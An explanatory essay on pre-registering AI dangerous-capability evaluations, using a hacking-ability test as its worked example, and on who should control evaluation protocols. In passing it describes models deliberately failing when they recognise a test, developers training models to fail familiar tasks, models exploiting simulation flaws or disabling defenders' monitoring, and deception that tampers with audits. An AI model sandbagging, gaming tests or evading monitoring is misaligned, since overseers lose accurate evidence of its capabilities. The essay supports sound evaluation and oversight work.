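Suppose again that a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, and an outside evaluator has forty practice networks to test it on. The developer hopes to show that the model could not carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. The two sides need to agree on what evidence would support that claim before either sees a score.

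The developer and the tester first have to choose a claim that could be true. Leading models took over undefended practice networks in AISI's tests in 2026, so nobody could now rule out that ability for a model of similar strength. A more useful question is whether the model can take over a defended network. But then the two sides also have to negotiate how strong the defence should be. AI attackers do much worse against a strong AI defender, so a developer that wants a low score has a reason to ask for the best defender available. The protocol should instead specify defences typical of the companies at risk, down to the exact software.

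The table gives one possible plan, which draws on the AI Security Institute, OpenAI and the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The last column shows which parts they propose and which are inferred from evidence on how test conditions change results. The numbers are illustrative, and the plan assumes that 300 million tokens cost about $300.

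| Part | Rule | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | With no human help and at most $300 of computing per attempt, the model takes over a defended network less than 5 per cent of the time | Illustrative |
| Model | The copy due for release, in a version that refuses nothing | AI Security Institute asks for such a version |
| Elicitation | Two harnesses, some fine-tuning, and further tuning until five changes in a row bring no improvement | OpenAI recommends the strongest credible setup; the stopping rule is inferred |
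| Tasks | 2 networks for a first look, 28 for tuning, 10 held back for the final test | Proportions from the International Network |
| Budget | 300 million tokens per attempt, with progress recorded at 10, 30 and 100 million | Inferred from AISI's results |
| Attempts | 100 in the final test, ten on each held-back network | Calculated |
| Cheating and refusals | Repair the problem and repeat the attempt; if that fails, count a success | Inferred |
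| Threshold | No more than one success in 100 attempts | Calculated |
| Action | Extra safeguards before release, unless the test rules out the capability | Inferred |

### The model and the effort

The AI Security Institute asks developers for a "helpful only" version of a model alongside the version they will deploy. It also asks for the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model. Testers need the helpful-only version to rule out a capability. Tests of the deployed version show how well the safeguards work, a separate claim that needs its own threshold.

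Different copies of a model can share a name, so a protocol can identify the tested copy by its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026), a study of AI tools for auditing websites, recorded the hashes of the model files it used. An evaluator who reaches a model over the internet can't calculate its hash, but the developer could register one, and an auditor with inside access could later compare it with the released model's hash.

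Even the right copy can perform badly if the developer's servers run it in a degraded state, for example with its numbers stored less precisely. The International Network suggests comparing some early results with the developer's reported scores. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, those scores might also be too low, so a better comparison would be an ordinary programming benchmark on which the developer advertises a high score. This check would detect a copy that was weaker at everything, but not one that was weaker only at hacking.

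The plan also needs a minimum elicitation effort, because an evaluator short of time may otherwise use the default settings. A stopping rule works better than a fixed number of days. If the evaluator is still finding improvements when time runs out, the result should count as undecided. The developer sets the release date, so this rule makes the developer bear the consequences of a short testing window.

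The evaluator withholds ten networks until tuning is over. The International Network describes its percentages for dividing the tasks as a rule of thumb, because the number of tasks available for tuning is usually what matters.

### When the score is still rising

On AISI's ranges, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so the plan allows runs of up to 300 million. The evaluator can get results for smaller budgets from the same runs by recording how far each had got at 10, 30 and 100 million tokens. These results may be a little low, since a model told it had only 10 million tokens might have worked faster.

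Full takeovers will be too rare to show a trend, so the evaluator should divide the attack into stages, such as getting into the first machine, stealing an administrator's password and reaching the control system. With ten stages, the plan might define performance as still rising if the average run gains more than half a stage between 100 and 300 million tokens.

Such a result is only a lower bound, so it can't support a rule-out claim. The evaluator could continue to a larger budget named in the plan, such as a billion tokens, or call the result undecided. The $300 limit reflects what the evaluator can afford, but an attacker determined to break into one power company would spend more.

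Some attackers would rather try many companies. OpenAI recommends that reports consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If c is the cost of an attempt and p is the chance of success, the expected cost is

c / p = $300 / 0.05 = $6,000

A criminal gang might consider $6,000 a low price for control of a company's network, so a developer worried about gangs would need a stricter threshold than 5 per cent, and many more attempts to show that the model was below it.

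### Counting successes

A model can succeed on a practice network in a way that wouldn't work anywhere else, such as by finding a file where the evaluator left the answer. It can also succeed in a way that the evaluator didn't expect but a real attacker could use, such as by switching off the defender's monitoring software. An evaluator that dismissed both as cheating would discard real evidence of danger.

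The plan could have two reviewers judge each run without knowing how many other runs succeeded. If the model's method would work on a real network, the run counts as a success. If the method relied on a flaw in the simulation, the evaluator fixes the flaw and repeats the attempt. If this can't be done in time, the attempt counts as a success, following Kasy and Spiess's rule of assuming the worst about missing results. The report should still give the result under the other scoring rules. OpenAI also wants readers to see which successes evaluators disqualified and why.

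Refusals can follow the same rule. If the model refuses, the evaluator rewords the request and tries again. If it still refuses after three rewordings, the attempt counts as a success. This can overstate the model's ability, as METR has warned, but the developer can avoid the problem by supplying a copy of the model that doesn't refuse.

The model might also hold back because it recognises the test. The International Network asks evaluators to report any run in which a model's output states that it is being tested, and warns that a model may recognise a test without its output showing this. Under the example plan, if the model's reasoning showed it failing on purpose in even one run, the evaluator could not rule out the capability.

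### What each result would trigger

| Successes in 100 attempts | Conclusion | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1, with performance level | Capability ruled out at this budget | No extra cybersecurity safeguards |
| 0 or 1, with performance still rising | Undecided | Test at a billion tokens, or add safeguards |
| 2 to 9 | Undecided | Add safeguards, or take one retest |
| 10 or more | Success rate above 5 per cent | Add safeguards |

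A model with a true success rate of exactly 5 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of at most one success and about a 3 per cent chance of ten or more. A result of two to nine successes is too uncertain to settle the claim either way. The developer has to add safeguards in that case too, because it is the one asking to go without them.

A safe model with a true success rate of 1 per cent would fail the test about a quarter of the time, and its developer could reasonably complain, so the plan allows a retest. If the pass mark stayed the same, a dangerous model with a rate of 5 per cent would have about a 7 per cent chance of passing at least one of the two tests. The plan therefore requires no successes in the second 100 attempts. This keeps the dangerous model's overall chance of passing close to 4 per cent, while raising the safe model's from 74 to 83 per cent. The evaluator must use the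 same model and harness both times, because otherwise the developer could adjust them in response to the first result.

The 5 per cent threshold applies to the average across ten networks. A model that broke into one network half the time and never broke into the other nine would average exactly 5 per cent, and companies with networks like the first would want to know. The report should therefore give the result for each network.

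A clearance also needs an expiry date. Attackers can keep improving their harnesses after release, and the same $300 may buy more tokens next year. The plan could require a new test after six months, or sooner if someone publishes a harness that does clearly better on the tuning networks.

### Fixing the rules first and the settings later

The plan needs two deadlines because the evaluator can choose the threshold before trying the model but has to try the model to find the best harness. The two sides should register the claim, threshold, scoring rules, number of attempts and action before anyone tests the model. They should freeze the harness, prompts and other settings after tuning but before the evaluator opens the ten held-back networks.

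*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most detailed guide to registering an AI evaluation. Two of its authors work at the EU's AI Office. It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The evaluator registers the plan at the end of the third phase. Pilot tests come later and can lead to changes, as long as the evaluator documents them. The evaluator then adds the final report to the register alongside the original plan and explains every deviation. *PREP-Eval* also suggests that the protocol could serve as the requirements in an evaluation contract, which would give both sides a reason to take it seriously.

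The paper doesn't show that the method would have changed any verdict. Five of its six examples apply the method to evaluations other researchers had already done, and the sixth is hypothetical.

The International Network calls pre-registration best practice for AI evaluations. Pre-registration means approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before the evaluator starts setting up the model. Drafting the report with blanks for the numbers is a good test of the plan, because two people who disagree about what "3 successes" would mean will discover the disagreement when they try to describe that result.

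Thresholds are harder to hold fixed because developers keep adding new tests. After reviewing OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, METR wrote that a developer would ideally publish its thresholds and not change them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggested that developers update their thresholds regularly but share each update with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses it.

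This would still allow new benchmarks and stop a developer from moving a threshold after seeing an official score. But the developer may already have run the same test privately. For the compromise to work, "any evaluation" has to include the developer's own trial runs, and a senior employee should sign a statement that no such runs have taken place. A regulator or a whistleblower could at least act on a false statement.

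Carro and colleagues offer another defence against registering a plan for a test that has already been run. If reviewers can ask for changes to the plan, a test the developer has secretly finished will probably no longer match it. Even a small change could be enough. In the example, reviewers might ask for a different defender on the practice networks, or the evaluator could draw the ten final networks by lot after registration.

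### How to register a secret plan

Some of the plan can't be public. A description of the practice networks would help the developer prepare for them, and a list of successful attack methods would help criminals. The developer may also want to hide that it has a new model. But most of the rules that could change the verdict are safe to publish. For example, knowing that the evaluator will make 100 attempts wouldn't help an attacker.

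Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. It is mainly about what to report after a test, but the same division works for a plan:

| Information | Before testing | After release |
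| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim, threshold, budgets, attempts, scoring and action | Public | Public |
| Name of the model | Trusted body, with a code name for the public | Public |
| Practice networks and attack methods | Trusted body | Trusted body, with a general description for the public |
| Developer's own harness and techniques | Trusted body | Public, except for trade secrets |

The trusted body could be a government institute. The Canadian department already names members of the International Network as suitable recipients for sensitive findings about how to get past a model's safeguards. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to keep a registered plan private, or share it with a secure third party or a review board. A trusted body can confirm the plan's date and contents, and its staff can object if it is weak.

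A developer that doesn't want to hand over its plan could publish a hash of it instead. A common method, SHA-256, turns a document of any length into 64 letters and digits. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to recover the document from the hash. When the developer later reveals the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the published one.

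A short or predictable plan needs an extra step. Suppose outsiders know every word of it except the threshold, which is a whole number from 1 to 100. They could write out all 100 versions, calculate each hash and see which one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string r to the plan and publishes

hash(plan + r)

The developer keeps the random string r secret until it reveals the plan. If some parts of the plan must stay secret permanently, the developer can publish a separate hash for each part, each with its own random string, and reveal only the parts that are safe to disclose.

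OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds". A hash of those thresholds would have let OpenAI keep them private during the test and still prove afterwards that it had not changed them.

A hash shows only that a document existed by a certain date. A developer could publish the hashes of ten plans with ten different thresholds, then reveal whichever one its model had passed. It could also never reveal an inconvenient plan. A register should therefore accept one plan per test, number each entry and set a date for revealing the plan. If the developer misses the date, the model should count as not cleared. Nobody can judge a plan's quality from its hash, so a hash works best when the developer also deposits the plan with a trusted body.

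### Changing the plan

Something will probably go wrong during three weeks of testing, and a protocol that allowed no changes would force the evaluator to report results it knew to be faulty. Either side should be able to propose a change. The proposal should state the reason, the date and which scores each side had seen by then. The decision should go to someone who doesn't work for the developer and hasn't seen the scores.

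| Proposed change | Before the final test | After anyone has seen a final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better harness or prompts | Allowed | Extra test only |
| Repair to a faulty network | Allowed | Allowed, with results before and after the repair |
| New copy of the model | Allowed, but tuning starts again | Full final test on the new copy, with both results reported |
| Different threshold, scoring rule or number of attempts | Only if nobody has tested the model yet | Next model only |

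These rules are inferred from what went wrong in medicine and elsewhere, but keeping good records of changes is already standard advice. The International Network asks evaluators to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It also suggests labelling every run as debugging, tuning or final, so that nobody can present a lucky tuning run as the final result.

Suppose the model succeeds in 4 of its 100 final attempts, which leaves the claim undecided. The developer points out that three of the successes came on a network where the evaluator had accidentally left an administrator's password in a public folder, and asks the evaluator to drop that network.

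The developer may be right, but the evaluator shouldn't look for faults only where the model succeeded. A missing file on another network could have made an attack impossible and lowered the score. OpenAI says such broken tasks are common. The evaluator should check all ten networks, and whoever decides what counts as a fault shouldn't know how the model did on each one.

If the password is the only fault, dropping the network leaves one success in 90 attempts. That isn't quite enough to rule out a true rate of 5 per cent, because a model with that rate would succeed at most once in 90 attempts 5.7 per cent of the time. The evaluator therefore has to repair the network and make ten new attempts. If all ten fail, the report gives both results, 4 successes in 100 under the original plan and 1 in 100 after the repair, with an explanation of the difference. The action can then be based on the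 repaired result, since an independent person approved the repair without knowing whom it would help. While the two sides still disagree, the more cautious result should apply.

The evaluator should also be free to run unplanned tests. These can raise a new concern, but they shouldn't cancel a planned result. A break-in that reviewers confirm as genuine is evidence of danger even if nobody planned the test. Another twenty failed attempts under conditions chosen after the fact would add much less, because someone who wanted the attempts to fail could have picked those conditions.

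Developers may consider this unfair, and an evaluator who tries enough things will sometimes raise a false alarm. The plan can limit the damage by requiring a quick repeat of any surprising success before it changes the release decision.

None of this helps if the developer can remove the deviations from the published report. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and protection from interference, and to be open about their methods and the terms of the evaluation. A list of deviations would fit naturally under these conditions.

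### What the reporting standards cover

Several groups have tried to standardise what evaluators report, although none of their work quite fits the cybersecurity example. STREAM is a standard for what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), it focused on chemical and biological weapons at that point. The International Network's guidance covers automated tests in which a model answers questions. It leaves out tests of AI agents that use tools over many steps, such as a model attacking a computer network, although the International Network says many of the same practices apply to them.

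The widest consultation is Evals-Consensus, which used the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of one another's answers and answer again, usually without knowing who said what. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the project as effectively a pre-registered consultation of people from government, industry, universities and evaluation groups. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports a systematic review that collected proposed practices from 52 earlier works for a Delphi process.

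Evals-Consensus had published its first guidance by June 2026. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations, and for reporting their results. Individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement of support. This agreement makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a request for basic information as eccentric. But experts who agree that a report should state its threshold may still disagree about what the threshold should be.

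RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which covers every stage of an evaluation from design to documentation, also recommends pre-registration as a gold standard, according to Carro and colleagues. They add that this and similar guides give few details on how to pre-register an evaluation, a gap they hope to fill.

A reporting standard can also come too late, since a developer can fully comply by describing a weak test in full after the model has passed it. Carro and colleagues criticize fact sheets that evaluators fill in after testing for this reason. They think these sheets can make questionable methods look better than they are.

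### Do models change too fast for a fixed plan?

Most of the example plan, including the claim, the threshold, the scoring rules and the practice networks, could be ready months before the model exists. Only the harness and the settings have to wait for the copy that will be tested, because developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, and a plan written for an earlier copy may be out of date by the time the evaluator runs the test. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute even uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations.

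A late change to the model is a bigger problem. If the developer replaces the copy on day 14, the evaluator has to repeat at least the final test. At $300 an attempt, 100 attempts cost $30,000, which is a small sum for a company about to release a leading model. The delay would matter more to the developer, which could avoid it by finishing the model before testing begins.

### Do fixed tests invite training to the test?

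The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, lists training to the test among the common failures of AI evaluations in the notes to *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, its podcast with David Manheim, head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus. A protocol can guard against this by fixing the rules but not the questions. For example, the evaluator can promise to use ten networks of a stated size and difficulty, then choose or build them after the plan is registered.

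Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that developers can use published tasks to generate many similar ones for training, so evaluators have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce this risk substantially. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on many developers' models and share only the results. A developer would then face tests written by its competitors, who would have little reason to make them easy.

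Evaluators usually suspect training to the test when a model does much better on public tasks than on private ones. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, they should also check whether the model does much worse on networks the developer has seen than on similar ones the developer hasn't. Such a gap could mean the developer trained the model to fail on the familiar networks.

### Do rigid plans miss new dangers?

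Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for dropping prespecified tests in 2024. The Canadian department also warns that overly rigid reporting can encourage gaming or limit innovation. Carro and colleagues reply that a plan is "not carved in stone" and that evaluators can revise it as long as readers can still see the original.

The example plan could reserve three of its fifteen working days for unplanned tests. Suppose that on one of them the evaluator finds that the model can telephone an employee of the target company and talk them into revealing a password. The planned test covered only technical attacks, and the model had passed it with no successes in 100 attempts. The evaluator should report both findings. The developer could truthfully say that the model had passed the planned test, but it couldn't use that result to dismiss the new danger, and it would need to decide on safeguards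 for telephone calls before release. The next protocol should include phone calls to employees.

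## Who should control the protocol?

Somebody has to pick the practice networks, decide whether a 5 per cent success rate is too high, and judge whether a misplaced password spoiled part of the test. The developer can make these decisions itself or share them with an evaluator. It can also hire an evaluator to make them, accept an evaluator whom an outside body assigns and pays, or submit to a test by a public authority.

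The table compares these five arrangements. Capture happens when people whose job is to check an industry end up serving it, intentionally or not.

| Who controls the protocol | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Security | Risk of capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer alone | Knows the model best, but may lack weapons specialists | None | Fastest | Fewest people with access | The industry is already in charge |
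| Developer and evaluator jointly | Combines both | Weak if the evaluator needs access to the next model | Negotiation takes time, but elicitation goes faster | One more organisation to trust | High, through access |
| An evaluator the developer chooses and pays | Depends on whether the developer wants the best evaluator or the easiest | Weak | Fast | The developer can vet the evaluator | High, through repeat business |
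| An evaluator assigned and paid from a common fund | Limited by the number of qualified evaluators | Strong on money, weaker on access | Slower, since the evaluator has to learn the model | Somebody has to vet every evaluator in the pool | Moderate, through the fund's board |
| A public authority | Varies by country; can use classified information | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Often slow | Used to secrets, but a target for spies | Moderate, through lobbying and job offers |

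The people who know most about a model usually work for the company that wants to sell it, so the most expert evaluators are often not independent. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the test. For example, they would give an urgent test to whoever can build it fastest. They want public bodies to do more of the work when companies and private evaluators both have reasons to play down a serious risk.

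### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an evaluator comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state's more polluting plants have had to hire an auditor every year to measure what they release into the air and water. Plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements. This happened even though auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

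Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to try something else. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
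3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been closer to the repeat ones.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of readings for particulates (soot and dust) were within the legal limit. Of the colleges' own readings, 59 per cent were over it.

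| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the colleges found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the new system.

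About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The difference was mostly in water pollution. It depended partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Those plants also had the most to fear from the regulator. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10 per cent.

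Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the effect of each one is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not test it separately. They think some of the changes would fail on their own. For instance, a higher fee without repeat checks might just give auditors more money for the same false report.

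### From 473 factories to a handful of developers

Gujarat had about 40 audit firms, and more wanted to join the new system than it had room for. AI has far fewer evaluators. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan et al., 2023), an early proposal for a joint body of developers and evaluators, listed six outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimated in January that the specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced models. If only two groups can run a particular test, choosing between them at random changes little, and the one not chosen will probably deal with the same developer within months.

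Random checks are also weaker when an evaluator runs few tests. If each plant has a one in five chance of a repeat visit, an auditor with 15 plants has a 96 per cent chance of being checked at least once. At the same rate, an evaluator that tests three AI models a year would have a 49 per cent chance. Repeating part of every important AI test would make more sense.

A repeat visit to a factory can expose an auditor who invented a number, because two competent people who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. An AI test can be weak even when the evaluator is honest and the result is repeatable. If the first evaluator gave the model too few tokens, a second evaluator following the same protocol would get the same low score. A useful check would need a different harness or a bigger budget, and the two evaluators might then disagree even if neither did anything wrong.

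Gujarat's regulator could shut down a plant that refused an audit, although around 30 per cent of plants filed no report in a given year, some because they said they were exempt. AI developers can usually refuse to hand over an unreleased model. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, yet it says its need for good relations with companies affected its work. Paying it from a common fund would not have solved that problem.

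The Gujarat experiment also did not test who should write a protocol or choose its tasks and threshold. Regulations already fixed the form of the audit report and the pollution limits, and neither the plants nor the auditors could change them. The experiment is still good evidence that companies should not choose or pay the evaluators who check them.

Duflo and colleagues expect reforms elsewhere to differ. They suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client. An AI evaluator might stay with one developer for two or three years and then move to another.

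### Assurance levels and a common fund

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, and a little private information | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to find, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
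| 2. Moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, internal documents and staff interviews | Secret training runs, and problems in systems the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; full access, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

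They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought the third and fourth were not yet feasible but might be ready during 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic this autumn had some features of the second level, such as staff interviews.

The "level 1" label is useful because an audit at that level can't support a rule-out claim on its own. A developer that advertised a level 1 result as proof of safety would be contradicting the level's definition.

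Many of the people behind the proposal have a stake in it. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Other co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which might carry out the audits.

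At the third level, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, regulators, customers and an industry levy as possible sources of funding, but they don't recommend one because they found little evidence on which works best. Insurers would want accurate results, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a more detailed plan for a common fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. Brundage and colleagues' estimates imply that even $10 million would cover up to ten audits at the second level, so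 the supply of qualified evaluators might well limit the fund before money does.

The greater danger is that the companies would control the fund instead of controlling the evaluator directly. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money, so the experiment did not test a fund that depends on the industry being checked. If contributions were voluntary, a developer could pay less after a bad result. A compulsory levy, set for several years at a time, would make that harder.

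Developers have a narrower view of when they need outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold, when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard, or when a test needs specialised or classified knowledge. For models far from a threshold, a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough. The forum thinks outside assessments should complement internal testing, not replace it, and that assessors should get only the information they need.

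It makes sense to concentrate scarce evaluators on the riskiest models. But a developer whose own first test was weak could escape closer scrutiny, as with the EU code's exemption for similar models. A basic outside test of every major model, with more thorough work on any that do unexpectedly well, would reduce this problem.

### Should a government run the tests?

A public authority can use classified information about weapons, and it doesn't need a developer's approval to keep operating. If the law gives it the power, it can also demand access. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a comparison of nine other industries, which found that public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to do more of the auditing where risks were high and information was sensitive.

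One objection to government control is that governments lack the skills. Thurnherr and colleagues say that bureaucratic inertia can slow the growth of specialist teams, and that private companies often attract people with rare technical skills. This is truer of some countries than others. Brundage and colleagues estimate that in January the UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and more people than METR and Apollo Research combined. Its American counterpart had far fewer resources.

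Political motives are harder to fix by hiring. A government may want a domestic company to beat foreign rivals, or may want to use the company's models for defence. European governments loosened the proposed emissions limits for the road test on cars within weeks of the Volkswagen scandal. A government could also loosen a threshold for a model's hacking ability, or set a harsh one for a company it disliked.

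Leaks are also a concern, because a government office that held copies of every leading model would attract spies. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a badly written legal requirement for outside tests could seriously compromise the security of models. The office could leave the models on the developers' servers, but then a developer might be able to watch the tests.

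Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public authority could develop tests jointly with specialists it hires. Much of the work on biology tests, for example, needs no security clearance, so the authority could do the classified part itself and contract out the rest.

### What evaluators lose without the developer

Shutting the developer out would protect an evaluator's independence but could make the test worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's reaction to an early audit by the group that became METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Anthropic's help would probably have made the model look more dangerous.

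Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get many of the same benefits from deeper access and better information about the model. They might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would stay more independent. That is reasonable if an evaluator has several months, but much less so if it has only three weeks.

One compromise is for the developer's staff to show the evaluator how to get the best from the model on practice tasks, while the evaluator keeps the final tasks secret. Keeping them secret is hard because evaluators usually reach a model through the developer's own servers. Some developers offer not to retain data, but outsiders can't easily confirm that they haven't.

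A neutral intermediary that both sides trust could watch the whole test and tell each side only what it needs to know. Special chips could instead keep the model hidden from the evaluator and the tasks hidden from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

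Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could submit one version of a model for testing and release another, because the version customers like best may not do best in a safety test. Volkswagen could not swap cars its customers already had, so it needed software that could recognise a laboratory. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the servers itself, so it could switch models.

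The simplest safeguard is for the developer to give each version a unique number and publish the numbers of the tested model and the released one. The numbers needn't reveal anything about how the model works, but outsiders would have to trust the developer to use them honestly. A hash checked by an inside auditor, as in the example plan, is stronger evidence.

Even if the hashes match, the software around the model may have changed. A developer can add a tool, relax a filter or send some requests to a different model without altering the original file. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to state the configuration they apply to, and to lapse when it changes significantly. Because companies change their products so often, someone would first have to define what counts as a significant change.

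Outsiders can also compare the models' answers. Researchers developed these methods to catch companies that charge for an expensive model and secretly supply a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, which the real model answers consistently and a cheaper one may not. Across 16 commercial services, it caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. In simulations where as few as 15 per cent of requests went to the substitute, it still detected the swap 95 per cent of the time.

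An evaluator could put such questions to the copy it tests, save the answers, and ask the released model the same questions later. But an honest company may run the same model differently from the auditor, as *API-TAIL* (2026) explains, and a crude comparison could mistake the difference for a swap. Dishonest companies can also adapt. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that swap models at random or try to evade benchmarks. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), methods that rely only on a model's output are often not very robust, because differences between related models can be subtle and easy to disguise.

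Safety testing poses a harder problem than these methods address. If a developer weakened only the tested copy's hacking ability, its answers to general questions might barely change. The copy that matters most for a rule-out claim is the one that refuses nothing. Developers never release that copy, so its hash can't match the released model's.

Comparing the two copies on ordinary programming tasks would also miss a weakness that affects only hacking. To detect it, an auditor would need to see the training records that connect the copies.

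### Dividing the powers

Different parties could control different parts of the protocol. In the example test of hacking ability, a public authority could set one threshold for all developers after public consultation. A common fund could assign the evaluator, who would choose the networks, the harness and the scoring rules. The developer would supply the model, its best hacking tools, and staff who know how to use them.

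The developer would comment on the plan before it is registered and again on the draft report. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities like these, with their responses on record, and want auditors to choose their own methods. If the developer objected that two of the practice networks had unrealistically weak passwords, the evaluator could leave them unchanged but would have to explain why in writing. Readers would eventually see both the objection and the explanation.

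If the developer shows that the draft report gives the wrong token budget, the evaluator should correct it. If the developer thinks the 5 per cent threshold is too strict, it can ask the public authority to change it for future models, but the current result stands. The developer has no veto over the tasks, the threshold or the conclusions.

The developer also can't avoid an unwelcome result by withholding help. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. In the example, a developer that withheld its hacking tools couldn't clear its model and would have to add the safeguards.

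Developers still need some control over secrets. They could ask to have trade secrets or attack instructions removed from the report, and an arbitrator would decide within a few days. The report would mark each removal and show whether it affected the conclusions.

Developers may object that an evaluator's mistake could delay a valuable product. They should be able to appeal to the same arbitrator, with a firm deadline. A veto would be a poor way to correct errors, because developers would have no reason to use it on errors in their favour.

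After release, a different evaluator should be able to repeat the test without the developer's permission, much as European authorities now check cars already on the road. The public model will refuse many of the tasks, so the developer should have to keep the copy that refuses nothing and make it available for retesting. Evaluators who work on the public version may also need protection from being sued or losing their accounts. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls for a new standard of protection for outside researchers who look for flaws.

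Some parts of this division have much better evidence than others:

| Power | Who would hold it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing and paying the evaluator | A common fund | A randomised experiment, but on factories, and only as part of a package |
| Retesting after release | A second evaluator | Repeat checks were part of the same package; road tests exposed Volkswagen |
| Helping with elicitation | The developer | Individual cases, including one where the developer's own harness did worse |
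| Choosing the tasks | The evaluator | Theory, and carmakers' tuning of cars to a published test |
| Setting the threshold | A public authority | Mixed, since governments also gave in to carmakers |
| Commenting without a veto | The developer | METR has published reports on these terms, but nobody has compared the results |
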